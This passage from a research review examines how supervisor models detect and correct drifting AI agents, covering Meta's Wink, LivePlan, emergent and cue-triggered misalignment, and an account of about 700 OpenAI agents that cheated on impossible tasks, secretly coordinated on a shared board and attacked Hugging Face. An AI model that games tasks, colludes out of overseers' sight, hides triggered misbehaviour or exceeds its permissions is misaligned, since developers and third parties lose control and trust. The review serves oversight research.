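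The alternative is to restart the agent in a new context that contains the original instructions and the facts it needs to continue, but not the drifted history. The best evidence for this is the takeover test by Menon and colleagues, in which two models that had not drifted from a fresh start drifted when they continued GPT-4o-mini's run. The comparison isn't exact, because the models that took over also inherited a portfolio of the wrong stocks, which a fresh context would leave unchanged. In the two-state example, an argument mainly raises the chance of recovery, while a fresh context should also lower the chance of relapse.

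A fresh start also discards useful information, including earlier corrections. Someone has to decide what the new context should contain, and if the drifted agent writes the handover notes, its goal may survive in them. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a version of this problem in which an agent saves its harmful goal to memory, which is then read by a new session with harmless instructions and an unrelated task. A fault in the original instructions or the model's weights will return after the restart.

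Wu and colleagues classify a reset as containment because it stops the unsafe behaviour without showing that the model could correct itself, so a reset is not persuasion either. They propose testing whether an explicit order to stop would override an unsafe trajectory, but did not run that test. Neither they nor Menon and colleagues compared an argument with a fresh context on the same drifted run. The trading task would suit this comparison well. Researchers could give copies of one drifted agent no message, a restated goal, an argument that lists the wrong trades, or a fresh context with the same portfolio, then compare their holdings ten steps later.

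No one has yet tested whether a corrective message works better than a fresh context, but the best guess is that it depends on how far the agent has drifted. When the context contains only one or two bad steps, a specific message takes little effort and keeps the agent's useful work. After a long stretch of drift, a fresh context with notes from a source other than the drifted agent is probably safer.

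## Supervising models that correct agents during a task

The reminders in the last section were sent at fixed points, whatever the agent was doing. An overseer has to read what the agent has done, decide whether something is wrong, and write a message that addresses the specific problem. Several groups built such overseers in 2026. Most of their results concern actions the agents took, which were editing code, searching for information or issuing refunds in a simulated shop, but few of the problems were unsafe. One study rated potential harm to hospital patients, but its models only described what they would do.

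### A supervisor for coding agents at Meta

*Wink* describes a system that Meta runs alongside the coding agents its engineers use. It works as follows:

1. Every few steps (five in one of the tests), the harness sends the whole trajectory so far to a second model, along with a list of known misbehaviours.
2. The second model reports whether it detects any of them, and which.
3. If it does, it writes guidance in plain text, a set of dos and don'ts that usually asks the agent to reflect and try something else.
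4. After the agent's next action, the harness adds the guidance to the agent's context, marked as a system reminder. The engineer doesn't see it.

In one example, an engineer asked an agent to review code using a particular tool in its thorough mode, but the agent started reading the code by hand. After receiving guidance to call the tool with the right settings, the agent did so.

The agent keeps working while the second model reads, so supervision causes no delay. But the guidance arrives after the step that prompted it, and sometimes after the agent has recovered. A system like this suits faults that go on for many steps, and could hardly have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

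Meta's engineers drew up the list of misbehaviours from sessions that users had disliked, then had a model look for them in about 42,800 trajectories. The model found at least one misbehaviour in 29.2% of the trajectories.

| Misbehaviour | Share of trajectories | Safety failure or inefficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 15.95% | Either: ignoring a user's constraint counts, and so does explaining too much |
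| Failed tool calls | 14.02% | Inefficiency |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% | Safety failure in serious cases |
| Loops | 5.21% | Inefficiency |

Unrequested changes are the category closest to the behaviour an overseer is meant to stop. The category would include deleting a database the user wanted to keep, but it also includes harmless edits to an unrelated file, and the system doesn't grade how serious a change is.

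#### How often agents recovered

Another model judged recovery by reading each trajectory up to 15 steps past the guidance. It counted the agent as recovered if the misbehaviour didn't return and the agent made clear progress. By that measure, 90.9% of the 5,194 trajectories with a single intervention recovered, as did 79.1% of the 5,360 with several. For the group covering ignored instructions and unrequested changes, the rates were 87.8% and 78.5%.

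The higher figure overstates how well interventions work, since trajectories often get only one intervention because the first one worked. The two groups together had a recovery rate of 84.9%. The engineers checked a few dozen of the judge's verdicts and found that about 86% of the recoveries it had reported were real. If that share holds for all the verdicts, the actual recovery rate is about 73%, plus any recoveries the judge missed.

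None of these figures has a control, but a separate test on part of the live traffic compared 711 trajectories in which the detector ran silently with 759 in which it sent guidance. The detector flagged misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks in the silent trajectories and 15.1% in those with guidance, a relative drop of about a fifth.

The two-state model from the first section can roughly explain why a recovery rate of 85% came with a drop of only a fifth in the share of bad steps. The long-run share of bad steps is q/(p + q), where p is the chance of recovery and q is the chance of relapse, so p/q is 4.4 without guidance and 5.6 with it. If guidance doesn't affect relapse, it raised the chance of recovery by only 28%, which implies a recovery rate of about 66% without guidance. The true effect may be larger, because the detector reads the whole trajectory and can flag an old fault again after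 the agent has moved on. Still, many of these agents would probably have recovered without guidance.

Meta also ran a 15-day live comparison with the system switched on for half of the traffic. In that half, tool calls failed slightly less often (5.07% against 5.29%), sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These effects are small partly because they are averaged over all sessions, most of which had no misbehaviour to correct. The fall in engineers' interventions is the most convincing result because it doesn't rely on a model to judge the outcome.

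Four of the engineers sorted a sample of outcomes by cause. Among trajectories that did not recover, the agent had ignored the guidance in 37%, ended the task too early in 22%, and run into broken tools in 19%. Among trajectories that recovered, 39% involved getting out of a loop and 26% involved restating the original task with an updated plan. These restatements also told the agent what to do next, unlike the repeated system prompts that backfired.

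When an agent had strayed from its instructions, guidance sometimes led it to stop and ask the user. The engineers count this as a drawback, but stopping to ask would be the right response for an agent about to do something irreversible.

### Deciding when to speak

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that must both find faults and advise on them has an incentive to find them. Its system, LivePlan, separates the two jobs. An ordinary program checks each step the agent proposes before it runs, using fixed rules for ten patterns, such as repeating an action, editing code before locating the fault, or spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase of the work. When a step matches a rule, the agent gets either stock advice or a suggestion for its next step from an advisor model that has read the recent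 steps. The advisor is consulted only if at least five steps have passed since the last consultation. For five of the patterns, including submitting a fix without testing it, the program also refuses the action, up to five times in a row.

All ten patterns describe poor work rather than harm. But the check comes before the action, which would also be necessary to prevent a harmful deletion.

Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan with three coding agents on real faults from public software projects. They compared it with an advisor that commented every five steps (similar to Meta's), stock messages with no advisor, and an existing method that reads a finished run, writes a new plan and starts again. The table adds up the results for all three agents and compares them with the results for the same agents working unaided.

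| Method | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|
| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |
| Advisor every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| Stock messages only | 68 | 44 |
| New plan after a full run | 63 | 60 |

The advisor that gave advice every five steps rescued slightly more runs than LivePlan but spoiled four times as many. In one case, it told the agent to keep looking just after the agent had opened the file with the fault. By the time it suggested a fix, the agent had decided to give up.

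Some of these changes are due to chance. When the researchers ran the unaided agents twice, the outcomes differed on 12% to 20% of the problems. On the remaining problems, LivePlan's lead over the regular advisor was 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V3, 2.1 for MiniMax-M2.5 and only 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. LivePlan's results also include whatever effect its refusals had, so we can't attribute them to persuasion alone.

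#### Correct advice that did not last

Liu and colleagues inspected the runs that LivePlan had spoiled and found that the advice was nearly always right, but the agent had failed to carry it out. In one run, MiniMax-M2.5 was repairing Ansible, a tool for configuring computers. At step 14 the monitor detected that the agent had been reading code for too long, and the advisor listed all five parts of the repair, which matched the project developers' own fix. The agent began editing, but at step 56 it wrongly concluded that one of its edits was a mistake, undid it, and submitted an incomplete repair.

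Without the advice, the same agent had kept reading until step 24 and then repaired the fault completely. The advice may have stopped the agent from reading enough to learn why each edit was needed. If so, an agent given a conclusion by its overseer acts on it quickly, but the correction is less likely to last, and the overseer might do better to point to the evidence.

LivePlan's successes usually took more than one message as well. Of the 244 runs it rescued across two sets of problems, about three quarters received several interventions, and the average was 3.7 per run. In every rescued run, the first intervention came within the first third.

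### Training the supervisor

The supervisors so far were general models that followed a prompt. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained one for the job. Theirs was Qwen3-8B, and it watched a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions by searching Wikipedia. At each step the supervisor first makes a cheap yes-or-no judgement about whether to intervene. Only if the probability of "yes" is high enough does it reason at length and write a message. The training goes as follows:

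1. Restart the agent from a saved point in an earlier run.
2. Have the supervisor write several alternative messages, and let the agent finish the task after each one, and also without any.
3. Reward a message if the agent's average score after it beats the average of the whole group, including the runs without a message.
4. Train the yes-or-no judgement to rank saved points by q, the average over messages of |score with message − score without|.

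The agent's weights stay fixed throughout. Its average score for matching the correct answers was 42.7 unaided, 44.5 with an untrained supervisor and 49.4 with the trained one, which intervened about once per question. The trained supervisor also raised scores by 5.9 to 15.8 points for three agents it had never worked with. In a team of agents with five different roles, an untrained supervisor that commented on every handover lowered the score by 7.1 points and raised the number of turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the supervisor raised the score by 5.3 points.

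This is good evidence that a capable model doesn't automatically have the skill of intervening. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from correcting drift, because the supervisor was the stronger model and had trained on similar questions, so it may have just supplied better search ideas. Oddly, the formula for q uses the size of the change and ignores its direction, so the supervisor learns to intervene where a message has the largest effect, including places where most messages do damage. Since the reward is the final score, the method would need a separate measure of safety before it could teach a supervisor to stop an agent that gets good results by forbidden means.

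#### Where a message helps

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that the moment an overseer sees a mistake is often the wrong time to speak up. The researchers took 1,864 runs by two agents on household, shopping and app-programming tasks and restarted each run at every step except the last, with each of four kinds of help. This gave them about 82,000 continuations to compare with the original runs by final score.

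On the programming tasks, different measures of uncertainty were best for identifying failing runs and for locating the steps where help worked. Ranking the measures on these two abilities gave unrelated orders for one agent and somewhat opposite orders for the other. In runs that help could rescue, the first mistake tended to fall in the last third, but intervening helped most in the middle. Intervening at a step that a judge considered wrong helped less than intervening at one it considered right.

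A likely explanation is that a visible mistake often results from something the agent failed to look up much earlier. An overseer that waits for an unsafe command may therefore interrupt when the agent is hardest to persuade, even though the interruption is easiest to justify then.

### What follows a correction in clinical decisions

Most of these studies count a correction as successful if the fault disappears or the task succeeds. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, also looked for new faults. They took 300 medical cases (96 cardiology admissions from a hospital in China, 96 from an American database and 108 teaching cases) and replayed them in stages. At each stage, a model saw only the evidence available by then and wrote a decision covering diagnoses, tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient.

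A judge model identified the first serious error in each run, and the researchers continued the run from that point through the next two decisions in four ways. In one, the model received no feedback. In another, it was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In the other two, it received a correction that gave the problem, the right action and the clinical reason, in a structured format in one case and as prose in the other. A model had drafted these corrections from the evidence available at the time of the error, so the set-up closely resembles an overseer writing to a target.

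Groups of three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated every continuation for a sample of 150 errors, 50 from each source, without knowing which feedback had preceded it. Senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. A decision is "potentially unsafe" if following it could plausibly cause the patient moderate or severe harm.

| Feedback | Error resolved at the next decision | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two decisions |
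|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection resolved the error no more often than silence. The correction's uptake was almost 50 percentage points above the control, and the prose version did equally well (72.6%). This is among the clearest evidence in the literature that the content of a corrective message matters. In the multiple-choice tests, by contrast, arguments added little to a bare assertion. One reason may be that a bare rejection, unlike a bare assertion, doesn't name an answer to copy.

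But new potentially unsafe problems followed 30.2% of the corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. The 95% confidence interval for this gap of 10.5 percentage points runs from 1.9 to 19.1, so the true gap could be very small or nearly twice as large. In the two-state model, a correction raised p but also seems to have raised q.

The corrected models were still much safer overall. After a correction, the next decision resolved the error, was medically defensible and contained nothing potentially unsafe in 56.0% of cases, compared with 15.0% after a rejection. But only 39.6% of corrected cases also stayed free of new unsafe problems through the second decision.

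#### Why new problems appeared

Chen and colleagues suspect that the corrections became outdated. A correction fits the evidence at the time of the error, but new test results arrive before the next decision, and the model may keep following the old advice without reassessing it. In support, they found that claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a rejection. As a share of all cases, that is roughly 6.3% and 2.6%, so outdated corrections would then explain a little under 4 of the 10.5 extra points.

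The timing also suggests that something else was at work. The judge model rated a larger set of 236 errors from the Chinese hospital, and found new problems at the very next decision in 28.9% of corrected cases and 13.3% of rejected ones. By the second decision the figures were 45.1% and 28.3%, so the gap had hardly widened, although stale advice should do more damage as the evidence moves on. (The judge model considered about twice as many decisions unsafe as the physicians did, so only the pattern is informative.)

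Annotators rated 72% of the corrections clinically valid and found that 9% introduced a new risk. Chen and colleagues treat flawed corrections as a minor cause, but 9% is not small compared with a gap of 10.5 points. Accepting a correction doesn't seem to cause new problems. In the study, new problems followed 29% of the corrections that worked and about 33% of those that didn't, though the second figure is based on only about 40 cases.

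#### What the comparison cannot show

The study has no condition in which the model reads clinical text of similar length that doesn't address its error, so nobody can tell whether the new problems come from the correction or from the model having more medical material in its context to act on.

The overseer also sent only one message. A real overseer would read the next decision too, and could catch many of the new problems or withdraw advice that no longer applied. The patients' records were fixed in advance, so a model never got results for tests that the real doctors had not ordered. This removed the main way an agent could check a correction for itself.

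Clinicians disagree about what is unsafe. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement on whether the potential harm was moderate or severe was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The formal ratings confirmed that the original decision was an error in only 84 of the 150 cases. The results for those 84 were similar, with a gap of 54 points in resolved errors and 11 in new problems.

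### Replacing the action instead

A supervisor that controls an agent's tools can substitute a better action instead of trying to persuade the agent. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in the simulated back office of an online shop, where an agent handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A supervisor model saw each irreversible action before it ran and could replace one action per run. The agent then continued alone. The researchers deleted any free text from the replacement so that the supervisor could not use it to send the agent a message.

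They scored each replacement against a placebo:

effect = success rate after the new action − success rate after the agent's own action, replayed at the same point

with five continuations for each term. The placebo is important even for runs chosen because the agent kept failing them. When the researchers restarted such runs at a random step with the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

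On 62 runs heading for failure, letting a supervisor replace one action raised the success rate by between 30.6 points (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 45.5 points (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Yet GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosing the same runs afterwards, when it knew that they had failed and could see the whole record. Its repairs then raised the success rate by 45.2 points. A model that explains failures well may therefore be a poor choice for supervising an agent during a task.

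In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol made the agent read a document or an order. The other supervisors did this in 41% to 48% of theirs, and corrected the pending action directly more often than GPT-6.1 Sol did. GPT-6.1 Sol also tended to step in early. The agent then had the missing information but still had to draw the right conclusion, and could repeat its mistake. Giving an agent information works much like sending it a corrective message, and has the same weakness.

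Replacing an agent's next action means the agent doesn't have to follow advice for that step, but it can't convey a plan. Li and colleagues compared both approaches on the same runs, as two of four kinds of help. One had a stronger model write the agent's next action, and another sent the agent a message with a diagnosis, suggested next steps and notes on common failures. The message was the most robust of the four on both agents. An explanation can help more than one good action when a task needs many more correct steps, but replacing or blocking the action is safer for a deletion, where only that step matters. None of these studies compared messages with replaced actions on unsafe behaviour.

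### The cost of false alarms

Every overseer will sometimes interrupt an agent that was doing well. Meta's engineers required at least 80% of their detectors' flags to be correct, which still allows up to one in five to be wrong. Estimates of the damage caused by mistaken interruptions vary widely.

Li and colleagues found that intervening at a random step of a successful programming run lowered the agent's chance of success with all four kinds of help, by up to 14 percentage points on average for one agent and 32 for the other. Part of this drop is due to chance, because a run that succeeded once may fail when repeated, with or without a message. Canale and Soulis found almost no harm. Their supervisors interrupted between 1 and 8 of 25 successful runs, and success did not fall. But they included only runs in which the agent succeeded again in at least four of five restarts, which excluded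 the less reliable successes that an interruption is most likely to spoil. The true harm probably lies between these results.

Even moderate harm from each unnecessary message adds up when most runs would succeed anyway. Suppose 90 of 100 runs would succeed unaided, and each unnecessary message lowers the chance of success by 14 percentage points. An overseer that wrote to every agent would lose 12.6 successes and could gain at most 10, even if it rescued every failing run. If it wrote to only a tenth of those 90 runs, it would lose about 1.3 successes.

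Li and colleagues used this idea to build a monitor that learns from the outcomes they measured where a message is likely to help. The monitor has a harm budget, a limit on the share of successful runs it may disturb, set between 5% and 30%. With the budget, monitored agents did better than unaided agents in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. Without the budget, the gain was smaller in nine of the 12.

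Safety changes this trade-off, because deleting a database does far more harm than failing a task, so preventing one deletion can justify spoiling many good runs. The message's wording also matters. A safe agent told to "check which server you are on" only has to run one extra command, but one told to "stop and take a different approach" may fail the task. An overseer that isn't sure should therefore ask for a check.

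### Training agents on written critiques

Agents that ignore or abandon good advice might learn to use it better. Liu and colleagues propose training them on runs that contain interventions and rewarding them for following the guidance over the steps that follow. In related work, *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an expert model read an agent's past runs and write a critique and a better action for each wrong action. They then put the mistake in the agent's context, followed by a fixed message that the last action was incorrect, and trained the agent to produce the critique and the better action itself.

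They tried this with four models on customer service tasks and online shopping. In all eight combinations of model and task, it beat training on the corrected actions alone, by 8.4 points on average. The difference was largest for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on shopping. That model completed 24.3% of tasks before training, 31.6% after training on corrected actions, and 58.9% with critiques added. Training on critiques alone also worked better than training on corrected actions alone, so critiques evidently teach a model something that corrected actions don't.

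The expert usually needed more information than the agent had. It had access to reference solutions and the marking criteria. When the expert did not have these, the three smaller agents' completion rate on customer service tasks was 7.5 points lower on average. An overseer in real use rarely has such information.

These results don't show that the agents would heed an overseer, because no critic spoke to them during the tests. The agents had been retrained to avoid the mistakes rather than steered in context. The training data could even make them too compliant. Whenever it included criticism of the agent's last action, the criticism was correct, so an agent could fit those examples by always conceding. An agent that learned to do this might also concede to an impostor. In DuET-PD, training a model only to resist had the opposite effect, and the model rejected nearly all corrections. To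 teach agents to be selective, the data would also need cases in which the criticism is mistaken and the agent should carry on.

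## What words can change when misalignment comes from training

Persuading an agent back into safe behaviour only works if it has a safe tendency to return to. Most of the agents described so far had one, because their developers had trained them to be helpful and harmless, and something in the task led them to misbehave. Further training can weaken or replace that tendency. The resulting misalignment is in the model's weights, whereas the contagion between game players worked through the context. Nearly all the evidence on such models concerns written answers rather than actions.

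### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaw. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

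*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this kind of misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually avoided it. Other groups have produced it in smaller open models with different data, so the training recipe matters a lot. Starting with a better-behaved model doesn't seem to offer much protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose initial training had made them better behaved still became misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

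Whether an overseer could appeal to the old, safe tendency depends partly on what has replaced it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o associated with toxic characters in fiction and quotations. Strengthening the pattern made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. This suggests that bad training brings out a character the model could already play. If so, the usual assistant character may still be there to bring back.

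Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, they found that a trained model misbehaved most on prompts that the original model had represented as similar to the bad examples. The average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from those examples and harmfulness was −0.73. Models merely told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. On this account, the model's behaviour depends heavily on how closely its current context resembles the bad training, and there isn't one character to switch off.

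### Three repairs that pass ordinary tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested what happens when that resemblance is restored after a repair. They studied three repairs:

1. Mixing the bad examples with harmless ones during training.
2. Training on the bad examples first, then on harmless conversations.
3. Adding text to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour look requested or expected. When this is a fixed instruction, it is called inoculation prompting. The hope is that the model won't misbehave once the text is gone.

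The researchers then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each, and had other models rate the answers. They asked the questions both in the ordinary way and with a cue from the bad training. For models trained on insecure code, the main cue was a system prompt with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string and no request for anything harmful.

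| Repair | Model | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
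| Inoculation prompt, Hitler data | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

In the fourth row, the cue was a classroom framing like the one in the training requests. The last row comes from a model trained on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer, plus 3,000 ordinary examples. The sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was used first as the inoculation prompt and later as the cue. The cue affected the model's identity much more than its other answers. Asked without a system prompt, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models rarely or never did. With the cue, the inoculated models gave that name nearly every time.

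The cues that trigger misaligned answers can be hard to guess. After training on a mix of safe recipes and poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

Some repairs worked better than others. After later training on harmless chats, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, or about ten in 2,400, and most of those came from two of the eight questions. Inoculation also worked better when the model trained on answers it had written itself. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt drew misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them.

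### Why the next few replies are poor evidence

An overseer that corrects a target usually judges the result by the replies that follow. Suppose a target misbehaves in 0.4% of ordinary replies and 22.3% of replies that contain a cue, as in the first row of the table. If replies are independent, the chance of ten clean replies in a row is

0.996^10 = 96% without the cue

0.777^10 = 8% with it

So even if the correction had done nothing, the target would almost certainly give ten clean replies in ordinary conversation. Ten clean replies in the context where it misbehaved would be fairly good evidence that the correction had worked. If the failure rate were as low as 0.41%, an overseer would need about 730 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure.

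Asking the target whether it now understands the problem makes this worse, because a discussion about safety may look nothing like the bad training. The target then goes back to the code, which may contain the cue that triggers the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues describe some evidence for this from a 2025 Anthropic experiment with models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents.

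So an overseer should check whether a correction worked by giving the target the same kind of task again, with the same files, tools and answer format, while blocking any irreversible actions. Even this test covers only the cues present in it, and it can't distinguish a bad disposition from a repeated honest mistake.

### How easily training reverses it

Further training can quickly reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that training on insecure code had made misaligned, and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned.

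After longer training, the version retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the version retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject seem to suppress the broad misbehaviour but leave more of the original habit in place. Some other kinds of misbehaviour also remained above their original level after 180 steps, and the researchers don't claim that light retraining would fix every form of misalignment.

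Newer work confirms that the subject of the good examples hardly matters for the broad effect. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by training them on bad examples from 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries of financial text. They then retrained the models on good examples from each combination. Most of the retrained models gave almost no misaligned answers to a broad set of questions, whatever task had caused the misalignment. But these questions weren't designed to contain cues from the bad training, so a small amount of misalignment that appears only with such cues, as in GPT-4o, could have gone unnoticed.

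#### The effect of length and format

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how robust these findings are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to greatly reduce misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back, so the model seemed to have become resistant.

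Then the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the model could be misaligned again after its repair. According to the paper's abstract, matching the lengths also largely eliminated the rapid realignment, but the main text still describes rapid realignment with matched lengths. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the model's apparent immunity to being misaligned again depended on answer length. The experiments used one model and mainly one set of data.

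Format also affects how much misalignment training causes. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. This makes it risky to infer a change in a model's values from a change in its answers, though the misbehaviour is no less real for a user who receives it.

None of these results shows that an overseer could do the same by writing to the target. A model that is easy to retrain may still be hard to persuade, and the reverse is equally possible.

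### Tests of instructions and examples

A search found no experiments in which one model argues with an emergently misaligned model about its behaviour. The closest evidence comes from system prompts, and it is discouraging.

Dubiński and colleagues found that in the models trained on the Hitler data with an inoculation prompt, even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. A prompt to adopt the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant significantly increased misaligned answers. The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also produced misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, but not in the original model.

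These models had learned to link system prompts with bad behaviour, so they may be unusually bad at following good ones. The researchers also tried the prompts on models trained on the Hitler data without inoculation. Between 3% and 19% of answers were misaligned, depending on the prompt, compared with 11% with no system prompt, and there was no clear pattern in which prompts helped. An overseer couldn't have predicted a prompt's effect from its meaning. A corrective message that forbids the bad behaviour by name could even trigger it.

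Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested more directly whether words can correct misalignment, but they studied a narrower kind. They trained four small open models on advice that was good in its own setting, such as keeping research data so that others can check it. The models then gave similar advice where it was harmful, such as telling an app's owner to keep users' private data. The share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

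The researchers tried two remedies in the prompt. The first was an instruction that told the model the right behaviour depends on the context and that it should distinguish carefully between contexts. This lowered the privacy figures by at most six percentage points, and it sometimes made the problem worse on questions about gender equality and physical safety. The second was a set of 2 to 32 examples of good answers to similar questions, which almost eliminated the problem, except in Llama-3-8B on gender equality.

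So text can sometimes restore safe answers without retraining, and demonstrations did this far better than a general explanation. An overseer might therefore get better results by showing the target how a careful agent handled a similar case. The overseer would need to know which kind of case the target gets wrong and keep the examples in the context. The experiment doesn't show whether demonstrations would work against broad misalignment, or on an agent that has already started to act.

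### When safer speech is taken for safer conduct

A correction may also change what a model says without changing what it does. Fukui (2026) claims to have found this in groups of agents, in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (iatrogenesis is harm caused by treatment). Fukui is a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders. Some of them learn to express remorse fluently without changing their behaviour, and Fukui suspected that safety instructions might affect language models similarly.

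The study consists of 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. In each, ten agents played residents of a closed facility and talked for 15 turns while the story became more coercive, with sexual pressure, punishment for resisting and enforced silence. None, some or all of the agents received an instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. The instruction was always in English, whatever language the agents spoke.

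A program counted three things in the conversations: private thoughts, marked by brackets or asterisks (m), sexual words (s) and protective words (p). Each count was converted into standard deviations from an average and combined into two scores:

collective pathology = m + s − p

dissociation = m + p − s

Fukui interprets a high dissociation score as a gap between insight and action. In English, collective pathology was 1.27 when no agent had the instruction and −1.22 when all ten did. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00, which Fukui calls alignment backfire. Pathology fell in eight of the 16 languages and rose in the other eight, while dissociation rose in 15.

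#### What the scores measure

The dissociation score can't support the conclusion. If the instruction works exactly as intended, the agents use more protective words and fewer sexual ones, and the score goes up. Adding the two formulas gives

collective pathology + dissociation = 2m

so whenever the amount of private thought stays the same, any fall in pathology appears as an equal rise in dissociation. In English, the reported changes were −2.49 for pathology and +1.40 for dissociation. If both come from the same runs, private thoughts became less common, which is hard to square with a retreat into inner conflict.

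The pathology score has a different problem. Fukui's breakdown shows that the split between the two groups of languages came entirely from private thoughts, meaning text in brackets or asterisks. The instruction's effect on sexual and protective words didn't differ significantly between the groups. In the languages where matters supposedly got worse, the agents wrote more private thoughts, which could reflect distress but could also be a stylistic habit that varies between languages.

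The grouping also exaggerates the contrast, because Fukui sorted the languages by whether their pathology score had risen or fallen in the first stage of the study. A later analysis found a significant difference between the groups, but the upward trend in the "worse" group was not significant by itself (+0.20, compared with −0.49 in the other group). This suggests that the instruction helped in some languages and did little in others. The evidence for harm is mainly the Japanese result, which comes from an exploratory study with 15 runs per condition (p = 0.038). According to the abstract, a later comparison of three model families found that the instruction helped in English across models but backfired in Japanese only in certain ones.

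Most importantly, the agents only wrote text. The study has no separate record of their actions, so neither score can measure a gap between what they said and what they did.

When all ten English-speaking agents had the instruction, they refused 37% to 75% of the time at turns 5 and 6, when the coercion began. By turns 12 and 13, refusals had dropped to 11% and then 2%. The agents still objected in principle but went along with the procedure when they had to make concrete decisions. An overseer that read only the early refusals, or only the statements of principle, would have considered these agents safe.

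In another experiment, Fukui told Japanese-speaking agents to address individuals by name instead of appealing to the group. They used names far more often, but about 86% of their protective remarks still appealed to group harmony, compared with about 89% in the earlier study. One example was "Yuki-san, let's all protect each other together". The agents used names as instructed but did little more to defend anyone in particular.

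The trading agents that named the right goal but kept the wrong stocks are better evidence of a gap between what a model says and what it does, because researchers could check their portfolios against their statements. A similar test would suit models misaligned by training. Researchers could give such a model tools and a task that resembles its bad training, have an overseer argue with it, and score its tool calls separately from its replies. They would also need comparison runs with neutral text and with examples of good behaviour to find out whether the argument itself had any effect.

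## Vetoes and peer pressure in the Hugging Face incident

In the studies so far, researchers or engineers set up one model to write to another. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI started writing to one another without permission. A few of their messages held another agent back, but many more drew agents into an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This section is mostly about what the agents did, because the records include their actions as well as their messages.

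*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the messages. The three work at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got one tended to look for a way to cheat. Some of these agents found a place to leave notes for each other, and by 13 July this improvised board had carried more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Around 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

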